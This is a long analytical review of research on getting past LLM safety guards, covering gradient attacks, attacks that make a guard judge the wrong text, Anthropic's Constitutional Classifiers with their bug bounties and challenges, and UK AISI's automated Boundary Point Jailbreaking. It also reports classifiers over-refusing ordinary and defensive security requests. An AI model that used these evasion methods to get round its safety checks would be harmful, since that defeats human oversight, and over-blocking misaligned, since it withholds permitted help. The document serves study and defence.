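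The generic attack in the comparison adds 20 tokens to a harmful request, using gradients to choose tokens that make the main model begin a harmful answer, without taking the guard into account. The adaptive version is also optimised to lower the guard's harm score or, for LADE, to move the request away from known harmful ones. Each prompt had a budget of 200 steps with 128 candidates per step. The total of 25,600 candidates is a tenth of the 256,000 that researchers often allow for this method.

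| Detector | Attack prompts flagged, generic attack | Attack prompts flagged, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

Llama Guard 4 caught 91.7% of the generic attacks and none of the adaptive ones. The adaptive figures come from 50 prompts. The generic figures must come from a larger set, because no whole number of prompts out of 50 gives 91.7%. They are consistent with 300 prompts, probably 50 for each of the six language models in the main experiments. The two sets of prompts are therefore not identical, but that can hardly explain a drop from 91.7% to zero.

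LADE did best, and Lee and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A separate guard does not influence what the main model writes, so an attacker can work on fooling each of them more or less independently. LADE uses the main model's probabilities, so the attacker has to make those look harmless while still getting a harmful answer from the same model. However, the comparison measured only whether the detector flagged a prompt, not how often the main model went on to give harmful help.

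LADE's lead also depends on how hard the attacker tries. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues added examples of successful evasions to LADE's stock of known harmful requests and optimised the attack again. The enlarged version flagged 48% of the attacks and the original flagged 24%, about the same as WildGuard in the first comparison. They did not report a similarly strengthened attack on WildGuard, so the ranking of the two remains uncertain. Lee and colleagues had an interest in their own detector doing well, but they published the lower figure and stated that LADE is not fully robust.

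### Guards that judge the wrong text

Most attackers can't access the guard's internals or make 25,600 attempts per question. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) describes an attack that needs far fewer attempts and no access to the guard's internals or confidence scores.

A guard built on a language model usually receives a prompt that contains both the text it must judge and the question it must answer. In many guards, only plain text separates these parts, so an attacker can add text that imitates the format and contains a harmless passage. The guard may then judge the harmless passage instead of the harmful request, which goes on to the main model unchanged.

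Kanwat tested this explanation on Shieldstral, a small guard that the French company Mistral released in August 2026. The added material got all 75 harmful requests past the guard. A sentence telling the guard to disregard the request got none of them past, so the guard was not just following an instruction. In a follow-up on 39 requests, Kanwat replaced the harmless passage with a harmful one, and none got past. The verdict depended on the added passage, which is consistent with the guard classifying that passage instead of the request.

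Kanwat then tried 52 variants of the attack on five guards. The bypass rates below include only the harmful requests that a guard flagged without an attack.

| Guard | Harmful requests missed without an attack | Bypass rate, variant chosen in advance | Bypass rate, best of 52 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 50% | 71.7% | 99.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 72% | 73.6% | 100% |
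| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 11% | 81.7% | 93.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 44% | 71.7% | 100% |

The variant chosen in advance is a fairer measure than the best of the 52, which was picked after the results were known. The share of harmful requests that a guard misses without an attack also matters, because ShieldGemma's 100% covers only the 28% that it normally catches. In a separate check, the attack also got past Llama Guard 4 on all 29 harmful requests that the guard had flagged.

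OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard keeps the policy in a part of the prompt that user text cannot enter, but this separation did not stop the attack.

The explanation fits some guards less well than others. ShieldGemma let about as many requests through when the added passage was harmful as when it was harmless, so there must be a cause other than a mix-up between texts. Llama Guard 3 let 41% of the requests through when Kanwat added ordinary harmless text that did not imitate the format, so harmless text alone partly hides a harmful request from that guard.

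### What retraining repaired

Kanwat retrained Shieldstral so that a harmless passage could no longer lower the score of the whole text. During training, the correct score for a text *c* with parts *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on was

target(*c*) = max( *f*(*c*), *f*(*s*₁), *f*(*s*₂), … )

where *f* is the score from the original guard. A text that contains a harmful request and a harmless passage must therefore score at least as high as the harmful request alone. Training took about 17 minutes on one graphics card.

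Kanwat tested the retrained guard on attack variants and harmless passages not used in training. The bypass rate fell from 75.0% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, depending on the training run. The guard flagged slightly fewer ordinary harmless texts than before. It still caught only about 47% of harmful requests that contained no attack, because the retraining copied the original guard's judgement of ordinary text.

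The same repair had a worse side effect on Llama Guard 3 1B. It cut the bypass rate from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the guard then flagged 22.5% of harmless texts that contained the imitated format, up from 2.4%. Kanwat could not explain the increase.

Kanwat also retrained Shieldstral in a more conventional way, using the same examples with plain "harmful" and "harmless" labels. The bypass rate again fell to about 1%, and the guard caught 83% to 85% of ordinary harmful requests. But it now missed more than 90% of texts with harmful content in the added material. The guard seems to have learned to ignore the added material altogether, so an attacker could have hidden a request there.

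Kanwat generated the attacks behind all these bypass rates without using the retrained guard's responses. Kanwat then gave a search program the retrained guard's confidence score and 300 tries for each of 50 harmful requests. The program got 47 of them past the guard. A gradient attack succeeded on all 20 requests Kanwat tried it on, and at least one attack succeeded on 49 of the 50.

Another program tried 684 ready-made combinations without using the score as a guide, and succeeded on only 4 of the 50. The guided search achieved far more with less than half as many tries. But besides feedback, it had 500 harmless user prompts that the other program lacked, and it used one of them in every success.

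Most of these successes arranged the added material in a way that appeared in fewer than 2% of the attack examples used for training. Some of the remaining weakness is unrelated to the flaw that Kanwat repaired, since a search that added only harmless text, without imitating the guard's format, also succeeded on 26 of the 50 requests. Combining the retraining with special markers that user text cannot contain reduced the main search's successes from 47 to 34.

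Kanwat worked alone and was testing a repair of their own design, which would normally call for caution. But Kanwat recorded predictions before the main experiments, published the ones that failed, and added the search that defeated the repair after the first tests had gone well. The adaptive results cover only 50 requests and one guard, but the difference between about 1% and 94% is too large to be sampling error.

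### How strong the test of SelfGrader was

One detector appears to be an exception. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adaptive search got no prompts past the paper's proposed detector.

SelfGrader asks a language model to grade each request twice, once for how harmful it is and once for how harmless. In the main tests the grades run from 0 to 100. SelfGrader does not wait for the model to write a grade. It takes the probabilities the model gives to the different numbers and calculates an average grade from them. If *h* is the average for harmfulness and *b* the average for harmlessness, the final score is

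score = ½ · *h* + ½ · (100 − *b*)

and SelfGrader blocks every request that scores above 50. With equal weights, this means that it blocks a request whenever *h* is greater than *b*.

The adaptive test used random search, which adds text to the request, changes it at random and keeps the changes that bring it closer to a chosen goal. According to the paper's list of attack settings, the goal was to make the model more likely to answer "0". The model grades both harmfulness, where "0" means "completely safe", and harmlessness, where "0" means "extremely dangerous". Text that pushed both grades towards 0 would help the attacker with one and hurt with the other, and the effects would largely cancel out. The search may therefore not have targeted SelfGrader's actual score, in which case its failure shows little about how SelfGrader would perform against a search that did.

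The results for Llama Guard also suggest that the random search was a weak attack. It got 47% of prompts past the guard, while six standard attacks in the same paper, none adapted to Llama Guard, averaged 70%. The sets of questions differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but an attack that adapts well to a guard should do better than ready-made ones.

SelfGrader's results on the standard attacks are good but depend on the grading model. With Llama 3 8B, 2.5% of the attack prompts got through and SelfGrader wrongly flagged 1.9% of harmless prompts. With Vicuna 13B, an older model that could only use grades from 0 to 9, 18.5% of the attack prompts got through, including 55% of the handwritten jailbreaks.

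The false positive rate matters here because QGuard, another detector in the comparison, let none of the standard attacks through but also blocked every harmless prompt. SelfGrader clearly does better than that. It is still unknown whether SelfGrader would withstand an attacker who optimises against its combined score, and its designers ran the only adaptive tests in the paper.

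## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers against human attackers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a guard called Constitutional Classifiers. It looks mainly for requests and answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike SelfGrader's designers, Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its guard and has published the results, including the successful attacks.

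In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focus on stopping universal jailbreaks. They reason that an untrained person would need help with many steps of a weapons project and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

### From a written list to a working guard

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content the guard should allow or block. For chemical weapons, allowed content includes explanations of school chemistry, and blocked content includes how to obtain restricted chemicals. The developers need both kinds because a guard trained without examples of allowed chemistry blocks too much of it.

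A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate this material, paraphrase it, or rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. The developers add ordinary harmless conversations and train the classifiers on all of this data. To cover a new danger, they edit the list and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

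The first version has an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier reads the user's input and blocks attempts to agree on a code that would make the answer unreadable to the output classifier. As the main model writes its answer, the output classifier estimates at each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off when the estimate passes a threshold.

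A stopped answer cannot resume, so in practice only the highest estimate so far matters. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the output classifier on a mixture of the current estimate *s*ₜ and the highest one up to that point:

*p*ₜ = (1 − *ω*) · *s*ₜ + *ω* · max( *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ )

The weight *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token in each answer.

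### The closed test of the prototype

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions, a description of the system and two months to attack it. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could then submit once more.

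None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and only nine reports answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across several reports.

Anthropic usually quotes "over 3,000 hours", which is the cautious end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated it from usage logs and adjusted it to participants' reported hours, which participants may have overstated.

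Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading. Some participants reworded questions in such mild terms that the answers were no longer very harmful, and others elicited very long answers that earned points for their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the scores understate the classifiers' protection. One report appeared to be a universal jailbreak until they traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier raised a flag. They did not count it against the classifiers, but a real attacker would have benefited from the error.

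Sharma and colleagues also estimated how far partial success would get an attacker through a long project. They took the best participant's six out of ten as a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If every step needed a detailed answer, the chance of getting through *N* steps would be 0.6 to the power *N*, or about 0.6% for ten steps. Their own model, which they call illustrative, also gives some credit for partial information. It treats the steps as independent. This assumption favors the defender, because a jailbreak that works on one question often works on similar ones.

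The prototype had a fault that made it unusable as a product: it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

### Ten thousand synthetic attacks and the price of a usable version

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute from a smaller model, with a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. They tested it with synthetic attack prompts about chemical weapons. Anthropic's accompanying post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 10,000 such prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The paper reports the same rates for 5,681 prompts built with techniques that the developers had kept out of the training data. Some of these attacks were designed to get past classifiers in general, but none adapted to this version's responses, so the test was largely static.

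The new version refused 0.38 percentage points more of the ordinary traffic than Claude did alone, or 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. This increase was too small to be statistically significant, although it was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The paper's two main results therefore come from different systems. People attacked the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, while the more practical version was tested only on synthetic and recorded prompts.

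The classifiers provided most of the protection against the bounty participants, and Claude's training to refuse contributed very little. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' recorded prompts against several configurations. About 16% succeeded against a model without any safety training and 14% against the normal Claude. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

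### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a demonstration system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. An automatic grader immediately showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough to advance to the next question. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

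No one passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's jailbreak was borderline universal, because the entrant had to feed in parts of the last answer and substantially change the jailbreak for some other questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the other two winners used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. The successful methods included encoded text, role play and harmless substitutes for revealing words, all of which attackers had used for years against models without classifiers.

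Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes clear that the 339 are the people who got past the first question, so each had beaten the classifiers at least once. Each winner needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. After seven correct answers, the eighth still took at least three more hours. On the sixth question, participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader.

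Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They had a grader, whereas a real attacker would have to test an answer by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the demonstration system unchanged all week, whereas it would normally watch for accounts that keep setting off the classifiers and could repair any weakness it found. However, Anthropic warns that the classifiers it deployed in May 2025 were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to beat. A release candidate blocked 98.3% of recorded attacks from the earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for an older system, but participants had aimed those attacks at an early version.

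The jailbreaks that passed usually produced less detailed answers than an unguarded model, partly because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing answer. On the second question, they scored slightly higher than the unguarded model. Anthropic has better evidence from a small trial in which 24 people without biology experience planned how to acquire a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model plus a tool that ran an expert's jailbreak for them. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, and the group with the guarded model did no better than the group with only the internet. A trial with eight people per group could easily miss a modest benefit, and Anthropic cautions that other jailbreaks may reduce a model's abilities less.

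### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further attacks on the first design revealed a structural weakness, which was that the output classifier saw the answer without the request. Attackers could have the main model disguise its answer so that only someone who had also read the request would understand it. They could also split a forbidden request into pieces and scatter them through a long harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much two attacks of this kind reduced the model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find versions that reduce accuracy less.

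To fix this, the researchers built an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the response together as the response is generated. It used about 50% more compute than the original pair of classifiers. The researchers then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passes on only about a tenth of the traffic. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because the smaller classifier doesn't refuse anything itself.

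The final version, released in January 2026, replaces the small first-stage classifier with an activation probe. The probe reads activations from every layer of the main model. It keeps a running average of its scores, weighted toward recent tokens, so a single odd token is unlikely to trigger an alarm.

Training such a probe is awkward because each example has a single label for the whole exchange, while the opening of a harmful exchange is often harmless. Pushing every token's score towards "harmful" would make the probe suspicious of innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token a weight in training:

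*w*ₜ ∝ exp( *z*ₜ / *τ* )

Here *z*ₜ is the score at token *t*, averaged during training over the last 16 tokens. A smaller *τ* concentrates training more heavily on the highest scores. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange has little effect on training because its scores are low. High scores in a harmless exchange are penalized heavily, so the probe learns to avoid them.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

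final score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. The paper's separate tests of the probe used about 7,000 recorded exchanges, which could not adapt to the probe, so they only weakly support that claim.

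People attacked all four designs. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Running cost, first design = 100 | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
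| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone. It adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the 2025 version added 23.7% for the model it guarded.

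The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports. Anthropic compares the new flag rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, with the 2025 paper's 0.38%, which comes from those 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

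### How much the failed hours prove

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The attacker who found the one high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours. Participants testing the first design had found, after 27 hours on average, four jailbreaks that got it to answer every question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

These counts suggest that the system is stronger than the first design, but they are so small that the difference could be due to chance. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, a system no stronger than the first design would still show one or none about 12% of the time. The expected number of universal jailbreaks is 1.1, and a test of this size would find none about a third of the time.

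The tests also differed. The later attackers could earn up to $35,000 and received sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made them more effective. But Anthropic reduced the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so people may have reported fewer of them.

Total hours don't show how the work was divided. The 339 participants in the public challenge spent 3,700 hours in total, so they averaged about 11 hours each, a third of what the fastest winner needed. A few people working for several weeks could find attacks that a large group working briefly would miss, even if the large group spent more hours in total.

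Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts against the two-stage cascade without finding one jailbreak that drew answers to all the questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Failed attacks don't establish a minimum amount of work for someone with better methods, though a successful attack does establish an upper limit on the work required. Researchers published an automated attack on deployed classifiers later in 2026.

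The human tests do support the more modest claim that the classifiers make universal jailbreaks harder to obtain. Before the classifiers, anyone could look one up and use it, whereas the people who beat the classifiers were skilled and usually needed days of work. Anthropic bases its safety argument on this difference. In May 2025 it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, if it noticed each one and repaired the classifiers quickly.

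To test the repair, Anthropic divided about 16,000 recorded prompts by date, generated variations on the earlier attacks and retrained the classifier on those variations. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes, although deployment could take days. The false positive rate on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The later attackers had not seen the repaired classifier, so the test measures how well a repair works against similar attacks, but not how soon someone would find a way around it.

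### Government testers with more access

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI tested several versions of the classifiers before and after release, with far more access than the bounty participants had. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they had unreleased prototypes, models with no protection, internal documents on the design and its known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adjust it as they added each layer of defence.

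The testers found several universal jailbreaks. One hid the harmful exchange in an encoding that the classifiers did not recognise. Anthropic restructured the whole safeguard in response, because patching that one attack would have left related ones open. Another jailbreak broke harmful text into innocent-looking pieces. In some early versions, a false note attached to the text could switch off detection entirely. The testers also built a program that started from a mediocre jailbreak and improved it step by step until it was universal.

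Anthropic doesn't say how many hours this took, so nobody can compare the testers' pace with the public's. An ordinary criminal also wouldn't have most of the testers' advantages. But an insider or a thief could obtain some of them, and the flaws existed whether or not anyone had the access that made them easy to find.

AISI's results across the industry look similar. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) says the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. He attributes such gains to engineering work on safeguards, because a model's general ability predicted its resistance to jailbreaks very poorly.

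### Fable 5 and the narrow jailbreak

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had safety classifiers for hacking as well as weapons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company, the US government, AISI and others had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon researchers then found a narrow jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this jailbreak got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide a working exploit. The US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model worldwide for more than two weeks.

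Anthropic maintains that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, which the safeguards had blocked out of caution. That may well be right, but it also shows that a search for universal jailbreaks reveals little about narrow ones. A universal jailbreak matters most when the attacker needs dozens of answers, but in computer security a single working exploit can be enough.

Anthropic retrained the classifier within weeks. The new version blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and Anthropic says that CAISI's testers called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The new version also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company loosened a different set of checks, cutting Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. Because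 Anthropic keeps moving the thresholds in both directions, human testing of one version is weak evidence about the next.

Outside testing became less regular that autumn. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later in September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

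## An automated attack on two deployed classifiers

When UK AISI's testers worked with Anthropic earlier in 2025, they could see the classifiers' scores. In November, the institute attacked Anthropic's guard again, along with one of OpenAI's, using a search program that received only the feedback an ordinary customer gets, which is whether the system blocked each request. The institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published on 17 February 2026, reports that the program found a universal jailbreak for each guard and that each search cost a few hundred dollars.

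### Why a yes-or-no answer had seemed safe

A search program improves an attack by making a change and checking whether the result is better. If the guard returns a score, a fall from 0.98 to 0.97 shows progress even though the guard blocks both attempts. If the guard returns only its decision, both attempts get the same result. A strong guard blocks almost every attempt at an openly harmful question, so the program has no basis for choosing which changes to keep. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a language model grade their program's attempts.

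A standard formula from information theory gives an idea of how little the attacker learns. If an attempt gets through with probability *p*, a single query yields on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* · log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) · log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. That is one full bit when blocking and passing are equally likely. When one attempt in a thousand gets through, it is about 0.011 bits, and at one in a million it is about 0.00002. At that rate an attacker needs nearly 47,000 queries to learn as much as a single evenly balanced query would reveal.

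Since 2018, attackers had worked against image classifiers using only the classifiers' decisions. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the best-known method starts with an image that already fools the classifier and moves it gradually closer to the original. The attacker can measure the progress of each step by the remaining distance. Someone trying to get a fixed question past a text guard has no such measure.

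The institute has publicly described two parts of its solution. The program starts on easier versions of the problem and moves to harder ones as its attacks improve. It also looks for test cases on which its current candidates get different verdicts and uses its queries on those, because a case that all candidates pass or all fail cannot show which one is better.

Davies and colleagues first tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) on a simple guard, which they made by instructing GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to answer "block" or "allow". Random guessing never got past it, but BPJ did in about 25,000 to 30,000 queries. On average, BPJ was five times as fast as a version that used the easier problems but did not select its test cases.

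### Scores on the deployed systems

The first real target was the OpenAI classifier that screens user input to GPT-5, as deployed on 6 and 7 November 2025. The second was the set of Constitutional Classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 against biological misuse on 27 November. In both cases, the program developed a passage of text that, when placed before a harmful question, caused the guard to allow the question. The testers then combined the passage with questions not used in the search and scored the answers.

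| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries used in the search | about 660,000 | about 800,000 |
| Cost of the search | about $330 | about $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with further prompting | 68% | – |
| Best of 50 with further prompting | 80.4% | – |

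The testers scored each answer with a rubric that checked for specific technical details, so these scores are not bypass rates or attack success rates. An average of 25.5% means that the answers contained roughly a quarter of what the rubric looked for, not that a quarter of the attempts succeeded.

The averages also leave out every attempt that produced no answer, whether the classifier blocked it or the main model refused. Davies and colleagues include a chart that counts those attempts, and its averages are lower. The institute's public post gives the higher figures without mentioning that these attempts were excluded. Excluding them makes little difference for an attacker who can ask again, and the best-of-50 rows better show what that attacker would get. It matters more for someone who risks losing an account each time the guard blocks a request.

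The rise from 25.5% to 68% came from what the researchers call basic elicitation, such as prompting the model again. All the answers behind the 25.5% figure had at least partly got past the guard, so it probably reflects thin answers from the main model more than resistance from the classifiers. Treating 25.5% as a measure of Anthropic's guard would therefore overstate how well the guard held up.

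These numbers are also not a sound basis for ranking the two companies, because the tests differed. Anthropic supplied the questions for its own test, while the institute wrote a separate set to fit OpenAI's policies. The attack on Anthropic's system had to get both the question and the harmful answer past the classifiers, whereas the OpenAI test targeted a classifier that reads only the input.

UK AISI compares the result with Anthropic's public challenge, in which people spent 3,700 hours and only one attack fully succeeded. The contrast is striking, but the comparison is loose because the participants faced an earlier version of the classifiers and asked about chemical weapons, not biology. The program also sent more than twice as many queries as there were chats in the whole challenge. It relied on many queries rather than insight, and each query cost about a twentieth of a cent.

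Anthropic confirmed that BPJ was the first fully automated attack it knew of to beat Constitutional Classifiers with decision-only access, and that it would have met the bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI confirmed a narrower claim, that BPJ was the first automated attack it knew of to beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from human-written attacks. The qualification probably reflects earlier universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's monitors, which the institute found by hand and with automated techniques, and which OpenAI described in September 2025. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* was later accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and its revised abstract keeps the claim about Anthropic but drops the one about OpenAI.

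### From one question to many

The passages also worked on questions other than the one used in the search, which makes a search of 660,000 queries more useful to an attacker. In the experiments on GPT-4.1-nano, the program optimized passages for a single question from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the researchers regularly tested its current best passage on the whole collection. As the search went on, the passage worked on more of the other questions, including some on different subjects. How well it transferred depended on the starting question, and transfer did not improve at every step because the program was not optimizing for it.

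Davies and colleagues saw similar transfer against both deployed guards, and list its cause as an open question. The passage may disrupt classification in general, largely regardless of the question that follows, but they did not test this.

Because the attack transfers, the attacker can run the search once and then needs only a few ordinary queries for each further question. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that a universal jailbreak is most dangerous when it also leaves the model's answers detailed and correct. The institute's rubric gave some evidence that BPJ does this.

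### What an outsider would lack

On an ordinary account, the search would have been easy to notice. If the guard blocked only one query in ten, the search against Anthropic would have produced 66,000 blocked queries. If the company closed an account after 100 of them (an invented figure), the attacker would have used up 660 accounts. The OpenAI search must also have been fast, averaging between four and five queries a second if all of it ran on the two days in November.

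None of this stopped UK AISI, because its accounts were exempt from bans. The institute notes this in a footnote and adds that repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban. The $330 is therefore the cost of an attack that nobody interrupts. The experiment shows that the classifiers can be beaten when they judge one exchange at a time, but not that an outsider could have beaten all of the two companies' safeguards. The institute draws the same distinction and recommends batch-level monitoring to catch the search while it is under way.

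The price also leaves out labour. Specialists who had spent two years attacking the safeguards of leading AI companies took months to research and develop BPJ. A researcher at one of those companies needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The institute points out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people, who would have smaller query budgets and might struggle to make the method work.

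That is a fair defence of the classifiers' original purpose, but it is weakened by the fact that whoever gets the program working could sell the resulting passage to people without the skill to find it. Anthropic considers such a market in its risk report and judges it unlikely to help a weapons-maker, partly because the seller would have to keep anyone from reporting the jailbreak through the company's bug bounty.

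"Fully automated" also describes only the part of the attack aimed at the classifiers. To get past the main model's own refusals, the attack used a jailbreak that people had found by hand. Davies and colleagues call this jailbreak simple, and such jailbreaks are much easier to find than attacks on the classifiers, as Anthropic's earlier bug bounty also suggested. An attacker without one would still need to find it.

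Davies and colleagues also assumed that the guard always gives the same verdict for the same text. They did not test a guard whose verdicts vary a lot between attempts. Such variation would make each comparison between candidates less reliable.

### Disclosure and the first repairs

UK AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both reproduced it with the institute's help and began working on countermeasures. UK AISI said that by publication each had developed measures specifically against BPJ, which it did not describe, and that it was still working with them on further defences and tests.

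It also withheld the attack passages, the code, the jailbreak for the main model, some of the prompting methods and several techniques that make the search faster and more stable. The researchers checked whether these omissions mattered by watching experienced engineers try to build the attack from the public paper alone, and concluded that the engineers would need substantial further research to succeed.

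Davies and colleagues give three reasons for publishing anything at all. BPJ exploits general properties of classifiers, so the companies could not fix the problem with a single patch. Capable attackers were probably already exploring similar ideas. And defenders who judge each request separately needed to know that this was not enough. The secrecy prevents other researchers from checking the results on the deployed systems. But the two companies did check them, which makes the results more credible because neither had anything to gain from confirming that its guard had failed.

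The paper reports, without figures, some early findings on defence that Anthropic shared. Activation probes may resist the attack better than classifiers that read text, possibly because suitable passages are harder to find. Anthropic's newest design already included a probe. Training a classifier on successful BPJ passages may help it recognise new ones. Switching at random between two similar classifiers may also help, even though the attack can beat either one alone.

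### Anthropic's own run of the attack

Three months after the disclosure, Anthropic's researchers published a more detailed test. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a jailbreak reduces the quality of a model's answers. This mattered to Anthropic's safety case because the company had argued in its February risk report that someone who searched for a private universal jailbreak would probably find one that made the model significantly worse, though it noted that its testing had been limited.

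Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured the models' accuracy on harmless biology and science questions. Across all the jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost an average of 7.7% when it could reason at length. Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that disguise the request in a code, which the weaker models often failed to decipher.

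BPJ barely affected the main model's answers. A single search against Anthropic's deployed classifiers produced 135 working passages, and Opus 4.6 lost 2% of its accuracy when one of them was placed before the question. The researchers suggest that the passage misleads the classifier but leaves the question unchanged, so the main model can ignore the passage and answer. Passages that lowered the classifier's score more did not reduce the quality of the answers any further, so defenders cannot assume that stronger attacks will produce less useful answers.

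Zhu and colleagues measured the bypass rate using 25 harmful biology prompts and the latest deployed classifier. BPJ got 92% to 100% of the prompts past it on the three models the classifiers protect, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

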